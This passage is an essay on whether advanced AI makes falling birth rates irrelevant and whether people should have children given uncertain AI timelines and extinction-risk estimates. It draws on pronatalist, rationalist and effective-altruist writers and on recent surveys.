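The argument that AGI makes falling fertility moot is also weaker if, as Spears and Geruso hold, good lives have value in themselves. *Fertility Roundup 5* makes a similar point about whole societies in a passage on South Korea, where automation might delay collapse for a while, but soon nobody would be left to make up the society. A critic of Spears and Geruso in *Debate* objects that doubling the population would also double the number of people with depression, from 280 million to 560 million, and the number living in war zones or under totalitarian rule.

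A researcher who works with Spears and Geruso raises a less familiar doubt in the same discussion. Suppose that after 200 billion human lives' worth of progress, someone invents a technology that soon kills everyone. Having more people today would bring the invention forward without changing how many people ever live. The researcher offers this only as a simplified example and still leans 60% towards thinking depopulation is bad. A reader objects that safety measures and the arrival of AGI would probably affect the date more than population size would.

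But if AGI goes well, low fertility does not yet put most of these lives and cultures at risk. Depopulation takes generations, and people with far more wealth and cheap childcare could choose to have more children. Low fertility is a more serious problem if we care about people for their own sake, but it becomes urgent only if AGI is late or leaves people unable or unwilling to have more children.

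### The Collinses

When Malcolm and Simone Collins, who run a pronatalist foundation, wrote about demographic collapse on the EA Forum, a reader said that progress in AI would probably make any collapse irrelevant. Simone Collins replied that AI "could be a deus ex machina here", but that this was no reason to dismiss the problem. She wrote that people could say the same about almost anything, from climate change to the existential risks of AGI.

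That comparison works better for some problems than for others. AI that can do most human work would directly relieve a labour shortage, but it would still have to invent and build something to stop climate change. People could count on AGI to remove its own risks only if it were already safe.

She has a better answer in her stated aims, which are to keep cultures and ethnic groups from dying out and to preserve a wide range of ways of life. Machines that do the work of a vanished people don't bring back its culture. Mowshowitz reports in *Fertility Roundup 2* that the couple have proposed small cultures that embrace large families to further these aims. He doubts that such cultures could last without isolating themselves as thoroughly as the Amish do.

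Malcolm Collins wrote on LessWrong that collapsing birth rates are probably a big deal, "assuming we solve AI alignment". This is hard to defend as an economic claim, because an aligned AGI would make up for the missing workers. It makes more sense as a claim about culture, since if AI leaves humans in charge of their future, it matters which cultures survive to shape it. The Collinses' cultural argument is therefore consistent, but their warnings about crumbling infrastructure and economic trouble still depend on AGI coming late.

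### Elon Musk

Musk's warnings are harder to reconcile with his forecasts. In 2025 he wrote that low birth rates "will end civilization", according to NPR's *As birthrates tumble, some progressives say the left needs to offer ideas* (2026). In August 2026 he responded to Singapore's fertility of 0.87 with "Humans are disappearing", according to AsiaOne's *Elon Musk weighs in again after warning Singapore was 'going extinct'* (2026).

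But he also expects machines to replace human labour very soon. At a 2024 event, he warned of population collapse and predicted that Tesla's humanoid robots could go on sale in 2026, Asia Business Daily reported. According to Longport's summary of a 2025 podcast, he said that AI smarter than any individual human in every respect might arrive in 2026. He told an audience that the human economy would one day seem "very quaint in retrospect", according to Fortune (2025).

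If he means that civilisation will end because it runs out of workers, these views conflict. With 0.87 births per woman and no immigration, a population would take about 160 years to shrink by 99%, and he expects AI to surpass people long before that. If he wants there to be more human beings, he can hold both views, because robots don't increase the number of humans.

Musk also hopes that AI will raise birth rates. In August 2025 he suggested that it might be the "only hope" of reversing Japan's population decline (Verma, 2025, *Elon Musk Makes Big Claim, Predicts This Country Will Lose 1 Million*). The same year he predicted on X that AI would increase the birth rate, adding that "we're gonna program it that way", according to Futurism.

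This reconciles his two positions, since powerful AI would then be the cure for low fertility. But he did not explain how it would work, and he himself called the prediction counter-intuitive. Futurism objected that chatbots seem more likely to isolate people than to bring them together. Sumner's two extremes also give reason for caution, because the same technology could make it easier both to raise children and to live without them.

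Smith suggests, more practically, that Musk fund research into what raises birth rates. He put Musk's fortune at more than $750 billion in January 2026 and calculated that 1% of it would probably pay for at least two decades of this research.

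## Whether to have children when AGI may be near

Someone who thinks AGI makes falling fertility moot for civilisation can still have good reasons to want a child. The mootness argument is about whether the economy will need more workers and inventors in 2060, and hardly anyone has a baby to supply them. Mowshowitz expects AI to make long-range forecasts based on birth rates irrelevant, yet he tells people who fear AI to have children anyway. A person can also, without contradiction, want the birth rate to rise but decide against having a child because of their health, their work or what they expect the child to live through.

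Rationalists have argued for years about whether to have children, and the dates of their posts matter because AGI forecasts have shortened since most of them wrote. *Should you have children?* (2024), by the LessWrong user Sherrinford, summarises the 26 posts then tagged "family planning" on the site. The early ones, from 2010 on, are mostly about happiness, time and money. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, the user Yoreth asked whether AI timelines had become too short for having children. Yoreth wondered whether it would be a parent's fault if AI killed their children, and how a parent could avoid mourning the children from the first day.

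### Is it fair to the child?

Julia Wise, a mother in the effective altruism community, takes up this worry in *Raising children on the eve of AI*, from February 2024. In the 1980s, the parents of one of her friends asked their priest whether it was all right to have a child when nuclear war might come, and he said yes. Wise agrees, because she thinks it is better for a child who will have a reasonably happy life to live and die early than never to be born. Most children over one seem to her to be having a pretty good time, so she thinks even another five or ten years would be well worth it for her own children. Her older children told her they are glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer.

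Her children's answer is weak evidence, since almost any happy child would give it. A short life can be good for the person living it, but parents might still be wrong to start one they expect to be short.

Others appeal to history. A reader of Nikola Jurkovic's *Mourning a life without AI* (November 2025) points out that about half of all children ever born died before they were 15. If a 50% risk of early death were reason enough not to have children, nobody should have had them until industrial times. In *The need for a structured framework* (December 2024), Sherrinford rejects this kind of argument because people in terrible times may have decided badly or done what everyone did. That is a fair objection to treating our ancestors' choices as a guide, but the comparison still has some force because few people today think those births were wrong.

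An antinatalist, someone who thinks it unethical to create any human life, told Jurkovic's readers that nobody chooses to have a child who they know will die of cancer at ten. Another reader replied that such a child dies before its classmates, whereas in an extinction they all die together. That reader added that they would still have wanted to be born even if their parents had known they would die at ten. The antinatalist's example also assumes that the parents know their child will die. Parents who think AI might kill their child are more like parents in 1750, who knew that children often died.

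The nuclear comparison has a similar limit. In *You will be OK*, Boaz Barak, who works on AI alignment at OpenAI, notes that a generation of Americans and Russians went about their lives under a real threat of total nuclear war. People can evidently live well under such a threat, but that doesn't make the danger from AI any smaller, and we can make the comparison only because that war didn't happen.

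Most of these replies assume that death is the worst that could happen. Wise admits that she hasn't thought through dystopias or torture, and urges undecided people to think about them more. A commenter on Mowshowitz's advice warned of futures in which a child might "suffer unimaginably", according to *Should you have children?* Sherrinford argues that the kind of catastrophe matters even without such extremes. A life of five happy years that ended suddenly might be worth living, but a slower disaster could involve much more suffering.

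Parents accept these risks for a child they cannot ask, whereas adults who choose to go on living accept them only for themselves. A parent's own appetite for risk is therefore a poor guide to whether to have a child, although the risks don't make having one wrong, since every birth exposes a child to dangers. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. That argument is about people who already exist and will otherwise die of something else, and it doesn't carry over to a child who has not been conceived and so has no fatal condition to treat.

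### What an expected lifespan leaves out

Suppose, for illustration, that a child born today has a 20% chance of dying at age 10 because of AI, and otherwise lives to 80. The child's expected lifespan is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 80 = 66 years. Each additional ten percentage points of risk lowers it by seven years. Jurkovic puts the chance of doom at about two-thirds, which would lower it to about 33.

The expected 66 years is an average, and no child in the example lives exactly that long. If the danger is extinction, every family faces the same outcome, with all the children living to 80 or all of them dying at ten. The average also leaves out how good the years are and what it would be like for parents to fear for a child they can't protect. It doesn't settle whether a short life is better than none, which is what Wise and the antinatalist disagree about.

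The biggest omission is very long futures. Jurkovic thinks it more likely than not that AI will kill everyone within 20 years, yet he calculates his own expected lifespan in billions of years, because he sees some chance of a utopia where people live that long. In the example, moving one percentage point of probability from an ordinary life to 10,000 good years would raise the average from 66 to about 165 years. If those 10,000 years were instead as bad as ordinary years are good, they would count as negative and the average would fall below zero. The decision to have a child would then depend on tiny probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate.

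Even the 20% figure is uncertain. Elon Musk has put the chance of doom at about that level and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put it at 10 to 20%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Hinton also said that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Parents would learn little about the next ten years from an estimate for this century anyway. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

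### A child who may never need a job

In December 2023 Martin Kunev asked LessWrong's readers whether they would have a baby in 2024. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, who had wondered whether the last person to grow up employable at intellectual work was born in 2016 or 2020. Someone born in 2020 will turn 22 in 2042, but on the shortest current forecasts, people already at university may have trouble starting a career in intellectual work.

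This is a reason to worry about a child's income, but a life can be good without a job. In the EA Forum post *My kids won't be workers*, written after GPT-5's release in August 2025, Yadav imagines children who follow their curiosity and never need to work. Yadav describes the Indian city of Kota, where students commonly spend 18 hours a day preparing for entrance exams, and is happy to imagine the exam-preparation industry ending. But Yadav expects automation, if left alone, to widen the gap between most people and those who own or work for AI companies. Children without jobs could therefore be free or poor, depending largely on how governments share the gains.

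Barak is more optimistic. He thinks AI will most likely improve nearly everyone's life as much as industrialisation did, and he notes that people raised families even before it. A critic at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, replied that young people are reacting to the uncertainty itself. Experts disagree so widely that nobody knows what to prepare for, and most people lack the means to prepare for everything. Another reader said that wages may have taken up to a century to recover from earlier waves of automation. If so, even a transition that ends well could last a child's whole working life.

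Wise compares today's parents to people who trained their children as blacksmiths or shoemakers in 1750, when factories were coming. But she notes that it would have been premature to stop teaching those trades in 1750, and that many groups in history have wrongly believed the world was about to end. Her children still go to school. She has made changes that she won't regret if AI progress turns out to be slow, such as traveling more, giving more hugs and getting kittens. A friend advised her not to let children build their self-image around a career, which seems like good advice however quickly AI develops.

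### Parents who work on AI risk

For a small number of people, having a child might take time away from reducing the risks from AI. Anna Salamon and Oliver Habryka, two prominent rationalists, discussed this in February 2021. In Sherrinford's summary, the arguments against having children were that children compete with other big projects for time and attention, and make it harder to give up an income or move abroad. They can also commit parents to a view of the world in which change is slow. But some people find that children motivate them to work on these risks, or help them think more realistically about confusing subjects such as AI.

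Wise doesn't really believe the theories that parenthood makes people more productive, especially mothers. She thinks people can legitimately put the work first or make personal decisions without regard to it. But she warns that the field would be harmed if people came to treat childlessness as proof of dedication.

Short timelines make having a child a larger sacrifice for people who work on AI safety. Two exhausting years with a baby are half the time left for that work if AGI is four years away, but only a small part of it if AGI is thirty years away. But this matters only for people whose work could change the outcome. In his March 2023 advice, Mowshowitz says he can think of only "a very small number of names" for whom the answer is unclear, and that the reader's is not one of them. He adds that nobody can do creative work all day anyway.

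### Would it help to wait?

Yadav would probably wait to see AGI's effects before having children, and expects to be in their thirties when it arrives. Some LessWrong users similarly argue that if superintelligence comes soon and goes well, it should find ways to extend fertile life, so people who wait could still have children.

Sherrinford replies that the chance of having a child falls with age and that young people may be too optimistic about it. A delay of three years makes little difference to a 25-year-old, but it could leave a 38-year-old unable to have a biological child. Waiting that long would show whether the boldest current forecasts were right. If they were wrong, though, forecasters would probably move their dates back a few years, and the same reason for waiting would still apply. Barak expects people to recognise AGI only six months or a year after it has arrived, so there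 may be no clear moment to decide.

The hope of restored fertility is a poor hedge for people who delay having children, because it depends on AGI arriving soon, going well and quickly producing new medicine. They lose most if AGI arrives late, which is also when a child born now would have the best chance of an ordinary life.

Jurkovic doubts that he could have the family he postponed, even if AGI turns out well. He had hoped to raise children in a world like today's, and AI might one day let him do so in a simulation. But he thinks it would be wrong to make simulated children live in a world worse than the one outside if they could feel, and he wouldn't want to raise them if they couldn't. He therefore doesn't expect to have children "in this world or the next". Others who wait may not insist on a world like today's. One of his readers looks forward to becoming a parent after the singularity,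 when it would be possible to keep a child safe.

### Plans that survive a wrong forecast

Mowshowitz bases his advice on the claim that "Normal Life is Worth Living", even for people who think doom is likely fairly soon. A normal future may still happen, and people who haven't prepared for it will be anxious about it long before it arrives. He recommends saving for retirement and avoiding large debts other than a mortgage. He also thinks there are no good ways to have a better time in an unusual future by giving up a lot in a normal one.

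Children fit this advice better than pensions do. A pension is worth nothing if the world ends first, but Mowshowitz thinks children make life better even then. A month after their first baby was born, one LessWrong user felt that having the child would have been worth it even if the world had ended the next day. Not everyone will feel that way, and commenters note that the first few years can be exhausting, so people who expect the rewards of parenthood to come later have more reason to hesitate if they think little time is left.

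The advice is also dated. In March 2023 the most extreme forecasts Mowshowitz had seen gave a high probability of doom within the decade, and he thought that was long enough for people to suffer the consequences of neglecting their plans. Some forecasters now expect AGI next year. Sherrinford also objects that Mowshowitz never makes clear how much the child's own well-being counts. Mowshowitz says he would rather exist briefly than not at all, but he doesn't say how bad a life would have to be before he changed his mind.

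Barak's simpler rule is that people who can't affect the chance of doom should plan for the futures in which it doesn't happen. A reader objected that people wear seatbelts and avoid smoking because of risks well under 50%. Barak agreed that precautions are worth taking where people have some control. His rule works well for everyday worry but doesn't settle whether to have a child, because parents who can't change the risk can still decide whether to expose a child to it.

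Much of the disagreement is about forecasts. A reader who works in AI told Jurkovic that he had a better than 90% chance of raising a family in a fairly normal way if he tried. She later explained that she put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at about 1%. Jurkovic thinks there is an 85% chance it arrives within his lifetime. People whose forecasts differ this much could reach opposite decisions about having children even if they agreed completely about what makes a life worth starting.

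I think there is a strong case against anyone who is unsure which of them is right reorganizing their life around one forecast. People who want a child, and who think a short happy life is worth having, don't need to know when AGI will come. The forecasts matter more to people who reject that view, who take seriously the danger of a future worse than death, or who could easily wait a few years.

### Do worries about AI change people's plans?

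Worries about AI have spread beyond rationalists, but no survey seems to have asked whether they change people's plans for children. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), a CNN report, describes parents who wonder whether AI could end humanity before their children grow up. Young American adults are also increasingly wary of AI and concerned that it will take jobs (Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Neither report shows whether anyone is having fewer children as a result.

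Research suggests that people seldom forgo having children mainly out of fear for the world. In a survey that the Pew Research Center published in 2024, adults without children rated ten possible reasons. *Most Americans who aren't having children don't want to* (Cohen, 2026) reports that personal preferences dominated, such as not wanting children or wanting other things more. But the survey predates the most recent alarm about AI.

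AI may affect births more through work and money than through fear of extinction. For *Marriage, Children, and Life Priorities*, Kearney, Wilson and Barson (2026) asked nearly 8,000 American adults to rate imaginary lives. Never-married, childless people aged 25 to 34 thought that a good relationship, a fulfilling career, ample money and owning a home would each add much more to their satisfaction than children would. If they want those things first, AI that made careers or money less secure could lead them to put off having children.
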